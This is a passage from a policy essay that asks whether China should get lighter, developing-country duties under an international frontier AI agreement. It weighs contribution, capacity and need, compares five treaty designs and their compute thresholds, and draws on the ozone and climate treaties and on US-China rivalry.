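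In the climate debate, defenders of rich countries often argue that early polluters didn't know they were doing harm. Shue answers that this is a reason not to punish them, but that people can still be responsible for cleaning up a mess they made by accident. American AI companies can't claim ignorance, because the heads of several of them signed a public warning in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and then went on building larger models.

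China can't plead ignorance either. Its government signed the Bletchley Declaration the same year, and its developers also carried on. They now trail by about half a year in dangerous capabilities, whereas China industrialised a century or more after Britain. The history of harm is short too. The World Internet Conference report counts about 400 AI incidents worldwide in 2019 and over 7,900 in 2024, though many of these were ordinary privacy or security failures.

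China's open models are among the strongest that anyone can download. In a passage introducing the risks of misuse, the World Internet Conference report names DeepSeek's models as an example of how AI capabilities have spread and become cheaper. These releases help poor countries, but anyone who claims that China has contributed little to the risk has to count them.

China has also benefited from American work. Some philosophers hold that those who gain from a harmful activity should help pay for the damage, even if they didn't cause it. When rich countries say that poor ones gained from industrialisation, Shue answers that poor countries mostly paid for what they received. That answer is weaker for Chinese AI if several Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones, as US agencies allege.

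The contribution ground still supports asking more of the United States, such as a larger share of inspection costs. It may also support asking the United States to act first, since Shue has argued elsewhere that a party with an unfair advantage should act without waiting for an agreement. This argument strengthens China's complaint about being behind if the duty is to limit training. If the duty is to test models, it means only that American developers should start testing sooner, and a Chinese developer that later builds an equally dangerous model has no reason to skip the test.

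### Capacity: regulators in Beijing, clinics in Gansu

Because an AI treaty would bind governments but companies train the models, China's main task would be to make its developers comply, which philosophers call a second-order responsibility. This requires laws, competent officials and power over companies, and average income is a poor indicator of all three.

China has regulated generative AI services since 2023. In September 2025 it also began requiring labels on AI-generated content, backed by a mandatory national standard. The World Internet Conference report recommends these labelling rules as a reference for other countries. China's government would find it awkward to say that it can't regulate AI when its own experts hold up its rules as an example.

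A Chinese negotiator could reply that labelling a picture is much easier than finding out whether a model might escape human control. This is true, and the World Internet Conference report acknowledges that regulators lack mature tools for assessing models. But American and European regulators lack them too, so the shortage does not justify easier terms for any one country. It is a good reason to develop tests jointly, as the report proposes.

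Poverty in some of China's provinces is a better basis for claiming limited capacity, though mostly under other treaties. Closing coal mines can eliminate jobs in poor mining towns, so regional poverty matters a great deal in climate policy. Duties under a frontier AI agreement would fall on companies in cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou. A county clinic in Gansu, one of the poorest provinces, would have nothing to test or report. Regional poverty would matter more if an agreement also regulated everyday uses of AI, for instance by requiring every hospital to audit its software.

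Shue thinks richer parties should normally pay at a higher rate, because an equal rate can be unfair. He gives the example of three people with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, where the poorest needs $750 to survive. If each contributes a third, the first two can still live safely, but the poorest is left with $600.

AI budgets are also very unequal. Cai and Guan put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. A 1% levy on that investment to fund a shared inspectorate would raise about $2.9 billion from the United States and $124 million from China. These figures leave out state money, so they exaggerate the gap. Even so, China could fairly claim a much smaller bill, and perhaps a lower rate, but not fewer tests on each model, because a cheaply trained model can be as dangerous as an expensive one.

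Cai and Guan also propose a form of leniency based on capacity, in which the weakest states would adopt AI rules in phases. These states would start with basic data protection, open public procurement and training for regulators. Model evaluation would come only in the third phase, because Cai and Guan worry that a state with few qualified staff would otherwise assign them all to paperwork. The proposal is plainly not meant for China. Their capability scale for the Global South has no "high" category because virtually no country there approaches "the United States or China".

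### Need: using AI and training frontier models

The argument from need draws on the right to development. In a 1986 declaration, the UN General Assembly recognised that all people are entitled to take part in economic, social, cultural and political development and to benefit from it. In *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) note that this right is strongly supported in developing countries and included in the African human rights charter, but has been more contested than cultural rights. They connect this right with the idea that a state's legal duties should reflect what it can do.

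By similar reasoning, China's Global AI Governance Initiative calls for equal rights to develop and use AI. The case for an equal right to use AI is much stronger than the case for an equal right to develop it.

Access to useful AI is badly unequal. According to the World Internet Conference report, Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and AI chips often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much, relative to income, as they cost rich countries. *The AI Race* (2025), from South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, warns that such gaps could marginalize these countries.

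The usual remedies are money, training and technology. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, suggests a global hub for building skills and transferring technology, modelled on an existing UN centre for climate technology. The World Internet Conference report proposes development funds, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets. Letting a developer in Beijing skip a safety test would not help a student in Senegal who can't afford a chatbot.

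Few development needs require a country to train a frontier model itself. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) argues that countries can get most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost by adapting open models to their own languages, laws, farms and health services.

Climate ethics makes a related distinction between subsistence emissions, which people need in order to live, and luxury emissions. *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* explains that the distinction was meant to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels from being priced out of energy. Clean energy can now be just as cheap, which weakens the plea of necessity, though the article maintains that the distinction still matters. Open models could similarly weaken the plea of necessity in AI. For example, last year's model may read scans well enough for a hospital in Yunnan.

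However, a country that can't train its own models risks depending on others that could cut off its access. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes countries that rely on AI they neither develop nor fully control, and that must choose between closed American systems and open Chinese ones. After four years of chip controls, China has good reason to fear being cut off. That risk is a serious objection to limits on training, but not to testing and reporting requirements, which would leave China free to train its own models.

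The right to develop also has limits. An essay in the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) rejects both the denial of historical responsibility and a "license to develop in any manner one pleases". Either position would let a country keep the benefits of its industry while the rest of the world suffers the harm.

China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* contains similar limits. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official English version puts "equal emphasis on development and security", and the Chinese text, which the cybersecurity site Secrss reposted, makes public safety a precondition for developing AI. The initiative also asks all states, and "especially" major powers, to be cautious with military AI. China's best-known statement on AI therefore expects more of powerful countries, including China.

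### Lighter terms as the price of participation

Negotiators might give China easier terms simply because they need its signature. They did so in the ozone treaty, and some writers expect an AI agreement to require a similar trade. Stauffacher thinks binding rules on extreme risks will win broad support only if they come with access to AI. He compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose Article IV promises members help with peaceful nuclear technology. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) likewise combines fairer access and frontier model evaluation in one framework.

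This argument rests on bargaining power rather than fairness. China could demand major concessions because its developers are strong and an agreement without them would achieve little. Malawi, whose needs are far greater, could demand almost nothing. A stronger country has more bargaining power even though it should have a weaker moral claim to relief. Demanding special terms also doesn't show that a country is developing, since the United States does it too, as when it restricted chemical weapons inspections on its own territory.

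Access may also not be the right thing to offer China in return. Stauffacher is mainly concerned with the 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belong to none of the major international AI initiatives. China is not one of them, and he cites its open models as one source of the access that others need. China would probably want something else, such as chips or a say over the rules.

Stauffacher wants the same obligations for American, Chinese and European models, because he thinks rivals can negotiate only over neutral rules. But the threshold he proposes would favor China in practice. It covers models that took at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations to train and are well beyond the previous state of the art. Kimi K2 Thinking, one of China's best models of 2025, took roughly a twenty-fourth of the lower figure. A model half a year behind the leaders would probably not meet the second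 condition either.

Chinese developers could thus avoid most of the duties as long as they trailed, without anyone mentioning China's developing-country status. Diplomats might like that, but it would be a poor safety rule, because a model that can break into a hospital's network is still dangerous even if an American model could do the same six months earlier.

Some concessions would also give up too much. The agreement could still work if China paid lower dues or had an extra year to set up a testing body. But if China could refuse inspections, the other parties would lose the main thing they wanted from the agreement.

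### The same argument applied to India

India has a better claim than China on two of the three grounds. It has contributed little to frontier AI, and its average income is roughly a fifth of China's. Its capacity is harder to judge. Cai and Guan place it in their top group for the Global South. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) reports 18 supercomputers built under a national programme, four of them ranked among the world's 500 fastest.

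For now, India would have light duties under almost any agreement, because it has few frontier training runs to report. That could change quickly, since a data centre the size of Huawei's Horinger site, running at 40% of its capacity, could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. Abungu and colleagues point out that foreign developers might also use supercomputers or data centres in countries like India, which would make those countries' domestic rules important to everyone else.

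If an Indian company trained a frontier model at such a site and was excused from testing it because India is poor, Indians would face the danger along with everyone else, and foreign developers would have a reason to move their training to India. The World Internet Conference report calls this the "barrel effect", after the barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. India could fairly ask richer countries to pay for the tests and train its inspectors, but not to accept an untested model.

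Indian officials might see this differently. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if developing countries came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. They note that these countries have made similar arguments before, saying that a low-carbon economy would slow their growth and that public health mattered more than patents.

The argument for waiving drug patents was good because a waiver gives patients cheaper medicine and costs the patent owner some profit. Waiving AI testing requirements would save the developer some money but leave patients and others to bear the risk.

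If India can't justify an exemption for a frontier model, China can't justify one on the same grounds, since it is richer and already trains such models. The main difference would be that India could reasonably expect help with its testing costs for as long as it remained poor, while China could cover most of its own.

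## Agreement designs that could accommodate China, and their prospects

Negotiators could fit China into a frontier AI agreement in at least five ways. Only two of these, a country list and a grace period, would require them to decide whether China is a developing country.

- *Fixed country list.* An annex names the countries with full duties, and all others have lighter ones.
- *Activity trigger.* A country takes on duties when someone on its territory does something specific, such as training a model above a compute threshold.
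- *Pledges above a minimum.* Every country accepts a few common duties and decides for itself what else to offer.
- *Equal duties with assistance.* Every country that hosts frontier development has the same duties, and poorer countries get help. China may decline the help or pay for other countries' share of it.
- *Grace period.* Developing countries accept the same duties as everyone else, but later.

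### One treaty under five designs

Suppose a treaty requires members to report every training run above 10^24 operations before it starts, admit inspectors to the data centre, and pay into a fund that helps other countries test models and gain access to AI. The threshold would cover the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Suppose also that companies carry out such runs in the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not in Kenya. The treaty takes its country list and grace period from the climate convention, whose list of industrialised countries includes only the United States among these five.

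| Design | United States | China | India | United Arab Emirates | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Reports, admits inspectors, pays | No duties; can draw on the fund | No duties; can draw on the fund | No duties; can draw on the fund | No duties; can draw on the fund |
| Activity trigger | Reports, admits inspectors, pays the most | Reports, admits inspectors, pays the second most | Reports, admits inspectors, pays according to its compute | Reports, admits inspectors, pays according to its compute | No duties |
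| Pledges above a minimum | Reports; decides whether to admit inspectors and pay | Reports; decides whether to admit inspectors and pay | Reports; decides whether to admit inspectors and pay | Reports; decides whether to admit inspectors and pay | Has nothing to report; may ask for help |
| Equal duties with assistance | Reports, admits inspectors, pays | Reports, admits inspectors; may decline help or pay voluntarily | Reports, admits inspectors; the fund covers its costs | Reports, admits inspectors, pays | Has nothing to report; receives help |
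| Ten-year grace period | All three duties at once | All three after ten years | All three after ten years | All three after ten years | Has nothing to report; pays after ten years |

The fixed list would exempt China along with Kenya, and would give American companies a reason to train their models in the United Arab Emirates, where they would not have to report the training runs. The grace period would have the same effects for ten years.

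An activity trigger avoids both problems, but the United States would pay most of the cost. In early 2025 it had about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China had about 15%, by one estimate. If the fund needed $500 million a year and charged countries in proportion to their computing power, the United States would owe $375 million and China $75 million. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund capped each country's share at 25%, and Congress would probably insist on a similar cap.

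Pledges would be the easiest to sign, provided governments could agree on the minimum. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents collected in April 2024 and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The overlap may be smaller now, because many of the American passages came from a Biden executive order that Washington has since withdrawn. Still, if both governments worry about similar failures, they could plausibly agree to report them.

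Inspection would be the weak point of a pledge system. Each government would probably offer inspectors the sites where it had the least to hide, much as China chose a 2035 emissions target that it already expected to beat.

An agreement that combined equal duties with assistance would treat India differently from China while applying the same rules to both countries' models. The treaty would still need a rule for which countries may draw on the assistance fund, but it could use a test of need, such as income, without deciding which countries are "developing". China might qualify for a little help, and could state in the treaty that it would not take any.

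### How much could change during a grace period

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1998, the last year before China's freeze began, the country consumed 2.8 times as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it had in 1990, and AI compute is growing much faster than that consumption did.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country's compute grew at that rate, it would be 6.25 times as large after two years (2.5²) and about 9,500 times as large after ten (2.5¹⁰). The table compares this with a slower rate and with the growth of the largest single data centre, whose computing power Epoch AI finds has doubled every seven months.

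| Growth per year | After two years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, for comparison | 2.3 times | 58 times |
| 2.5-fold, as for AI chips sold | 6.3 times | 9,500 times |
| 3.3-fold, as for the largest data centre | 11 times | 145,000 times |

The ten-year figures show how fast such growth compounds and are not forecasts. At today's efficiency, a data centre 9,500 times the size of Huawei's Horinger site would draw about 2,700 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of the world's current electricity output, so growth would have to slow or chips become far more efficient. American export controls may also make Chinese compute grow more slowly than the world's. But even at 1.5-fold a year, compute would still grow 58-fold over a ten-year exemption.

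The two-year figure is easier to believe. A training run 6.25 times as large as Kimi K2 Thinking's would take 2.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which this requirement has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that trend continued, two years of growth in compute and improvement in methods would together be equivalent to about 56 times today's compute.

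How much a delay matters depends on the duty. Giving China two years to set up a government testing body would do limited harm if Chinese developers had to use someone else's testers in the meantime. A two-year exemption from a pause would be more serious. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower catches up in 12 months. Both figures are taken from a scenario rather than measured, but a grace period would have to be much shorter than two years before an American president could safely ignore the risk of China catching up.

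Two years is also long enough to build a lot of data centre capacity. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months.

### How published proposals treat China

No government has yet had to settle China's category in a binding treaty on frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, the only binding international treaty on AI. The convention's duties apply to AI systems in general, with no threshold for frontier models. Researchers have proposed agreements that go much further, and they mostly treat China either as a joint manager of the agreement or as the side with less compute.

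Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty makes the United States and China the only founding members of the council that would run the agreement, and each could veto any decision. Together they would fund the regular budget, on a scale they set themselves. The articles on definitions, institutions and training create no developing-country category.

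The draft's limits on training apply to everyone. It bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site for any other run above 10^22. The United States and China could therefore each veto sizeable training runs in the other country. India would need a Chinese official's signature to train a fairly small model, a condition its government would almost certainly reject. The draft allows the council to add members, and India would probably demand a seat.

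Gan describes another US-China proposal, "Plan A", from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI scenarios. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when models match top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both declare their compute, inspectors count the chips, and all training takes place in audited clusters. Finke assumes that China and NATO members agree to a common limit on training compute, and gives China no special terms.

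The treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* relies on a network of national AI safety institutes that would oversee audits and could order a pause. This would be difficult for China in practice, because its counterpart, CnAISDA, doesn't seem set up to test models. China could honestly argue for extra time or joint testing, but so could any other country without a testing body.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one scenario that is much more favourable to China. An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then agree on monitoring that falls mostly on the United States, because China has few chips to monitor. China might also get the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. The paper presents this as a way a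 crisis could unfold and doesn't recommend it as a design. But the scenario shows how China could get very lenient terms because of military pressure and a lack of chips, regardless of its income.

Compute thresholds can have a similar effect by accident. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the limits in four proposals, which the table identifies by first author. The last two columns apply these limits to Kimi K2 Thinking and the American model Grok 4, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

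| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Kimi K2 Thinking (4.2 × 10^24) | Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10^22 | 10^24 | Banned | Banned |
| Al Ramiah | None given | 10^25 | Free | Banned |
| Miotti | 10^25 | 10^27 | Free | Licensed or monitored |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | Free | Licensed or monitored |

In three of the four, the controls would have covered the American model but not the Chinese one, although the two scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index. The Grok figure is speculative, and Chinese developers may have passed 10^25 operations since then. Even so, an American senator who saw this table could fairly say that a neutral rule had let China avoid the controls.

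A lower threshold would fix this only for a while, because increasingly efficient training keeps moving capable models below it. Some proposals have the parties revise the threshold every year, and one pair of researchers suggests every couple of months, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could therefore keep an outdated threshold in place, and China would be using the same kind of veto that has protected its developing-country status elsewhere.

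Thresholds for new models also miss developers who adapt existing ones. Abungu and colleagues point out that people in the Global South could fine-tune powerful open models, and a Kenyan company might do so with a Chinese model. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model, and Kenya might have training to report under such a clause.

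Some proposals leave less room for China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a plan by Haydn Belfield that combines a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a US-led partnership of allies for frontier AI. China could join the chip agreement, but probably not the partnership.

### What developing countries are asking for

Besides differentiated duties, the World Internet Conference report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposes a UN platform that could gradually establish binding duties through conventions. It also proposes worldwide monitoring of frontier models and an emergency mechanism to suspend hazardous research. A government that wanted to shield its developers would not ask for such a mechanism, but the report doesn't commit Beijing to any of these proposals.

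China also negotiates at the UN alongside the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. At a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026, Uruguay spoke for the group and China, asking for training, technology transfer and "innovative voluntary financing" (Group of 77, 2026). It did not mention common but differentiated responsibilities or ask for lighter duties on frontier models. It did ask for respect for "national circumstances, development priorities and policy space", which China could later read as a claim to easier terms.

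Civil-society groups have explicitly asked for differentiated responsibilities, but their reading of the principle would put China among the countries expected to contribute. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, two coalitions of organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America told the same dialogue that a handful of American and Chinese companies dominate AI. They wanted global commitments to pay for AI infrastructure in the Global South.

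The case for a fixed list of exemptions is weaker than it might appear, because the developing countries that would naturally defend it have so far asked for money and a say on AI, which the list would not provide.

### Lessons from the ozone, climate and trade treaties

Earlier treaties suggest that once China is in a developing-country category, nobody will remove it. The United States tried and failed to do so under the ozone treaty, the climate convention requires China's consent, and almost any WTO member can block a new test for developing-country status. China has no category in AI yet, so the time to settle the question is when the first text is negotiated, while the United States can still refuse to sign and China has no such status to lose.

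An expiry date in that text would help. Finke surveyed nine agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. For a limit on AI training, he recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide the conditions for relaxing the limit. Negotiators could also set a fixed period for lighter duties, but without an organisation to decide what follows, because China would probably have a say in it and could use that to extend the period.

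China has also shown that it will give up benefits if it can keep the developing-country label. It did so at the WTO and with its World Bank loans, but it gave up little in either case. It would give up far more by opening a frontier data centre to American inspectors. On the other hand, China receives no special terms in AI today, so it would only have to refrain from asking for them.

The climate talks suggest that China will contribute to a capacity fund as long as the payments are called voluntary. It may also accept compulsory dues for an inspectorate, since it was the first country to ratify WAICO's founding agreement, which obliges members to pay annual dues. China evidently objects much less to a membership fee than to a duty that marks it as a developed country. An AI treaty could therefore fund its inspectors through compulsory dues and its aid to poorer countries through voluntary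 payments.

American politics is harder to predict than the Senate's two unanimous votes against easier terms for China suggest. On the day of the second vote, senators also approved the Kigali Amendment with China's later deadlines intact, so leniency towards China was not enough to block that treaty. But domestic law already held American companies to the stricter schedule, so ratification added little to their burden, whereas foreign inspections of AI data centres would add much more.

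A US president could join a system of pledges without Senate approval, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement. The next president could leave just as easily, so China might reasonably refuse to open its data centres in return for a promise that could lapse in January 2029.

### What military rivalry changes

A factory in Shandong that illegally made CFCs damaged the ozone layer without giving China any advantage in a war, but AI might provide one. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists uses in intelligence, targeting, and command and control, and quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Each side therefore cares about its position relative to the other as well as the shared danger. American companies lost some sales because China had a later deadline on CFCs, but the United States could lose its military lead if China had a later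 deadline on limits to AI training.

Rivalry makes the case for equal duties stronger than in any of the earlier treaties. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact that would not depend on trust, built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Special terms for one side would fit badly into such a pact, since each side would accept the brakes only because the other was bound by them too.

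The same rivalry makes equal duties harder to verify. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. For example, an inspector checking that a cluster isn't training a forbidden model may also learn where to aim a cyberattack.

In Gan's model, a pause also becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Each country will keep to it only if it would have time to respond to secret cheating by the other. That time shrinks because chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that cheated could reach the frozen frontier faster. In Gan's main example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under six after two years, and the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months,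 and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Plan A's pause would have to last five years, longer than either period.

These numbers depend on assumed costs and benefits, and on compute doubling every six months, which is faster than Epoch AI's figure for chip sales. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates.

It also creates a problem for the argument that China deserves a larger share of computing power out of fairness. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the main example, an agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months. A more equal division of chips would therefore require much cheaper inspections, faster responses, or some way to reserve the extra chips for serving users. Without one of these, the United States would have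 a security reason to reject an otherwise fair allocation.

Rivalry may also help in some ways. A frontier agreement could begin with just the United States and China, whereas the ozone and climate talks needed dozens of countries. Both rivals also fear accidents. Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

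### No cheap substitute for frontier AI

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund could pay China to give up CFCs because chemists had found replacements for them. A similar fund for frontier AI could not offer Chinese developers a harmless substitute that does everything a frontier model does.

This matters mainly for limits on training. A company can still sell a model after reporting the training run or testing the model, so the cost of compliance is modest and a fund could cover it. If the company has to stop training, it loses its future products, and its government loses whatever power they would have brought. No plausible fund could cover those losses, and compensation in chips would provide the means to train.

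Older models are a partial substitute for frontier models. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and would offer joining countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That would satisfy Kenya more than it would satisfy China, whose government wants frontier models partly because the United States has them.

For this reason, the Montreal Protocol is a better guide to reporting and testing than to a pause. Money can't motivate a pause, which would need something else, such as a shared belief that continuing is too dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government held that belief strongly enough in 2025.

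### Prospects

China would probably welcome a fixed list, but the United States would almost certainly reject it. The United States would be just as likely to reject a ten-year grace period, because any senator could work out how long China would be exempt. Both countries might accept a short delay for setting up a testing body if it applied to every country without one, including rich countries.

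The most workable treaty would tie duties to AI activity, apply them equally to all countries, and base assistance on need. China could keep calling itself a developing country because the treaty would not use that status to set duties or assistance. American negotiators could tell the Senate that Chinese developers had the same duties as American ones, provided the threshold for those duties was low enough, or a capability test broad enough, to cover developers in both countries. The two governments would mostly argue about inspections, as they would have to under any serious design.

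That argument is far from settled, so such a treaty looks unlikely within the next year or two. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September has no verification or enforcement. Lonergan classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other, rather than as arms control. In practice, the channel is close to a pledge system with a very low minimum. It could still be a first step. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding the more burdensome duties in stages.

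If an agreement starts gradually, with voluntary duties, American diplomats might accept a phrase about countries' levels of development to get a text finished, since it would have little practical effect on the United States at that stage. If later stages made the duties binding, China could cite the phrase as an agreed principle, and American negotiators would need China's consent to remove it. The negotiators would do better to attach any such wording to the provisions on assistance from the beginning and keep it out of the articles on reporting and inspection.
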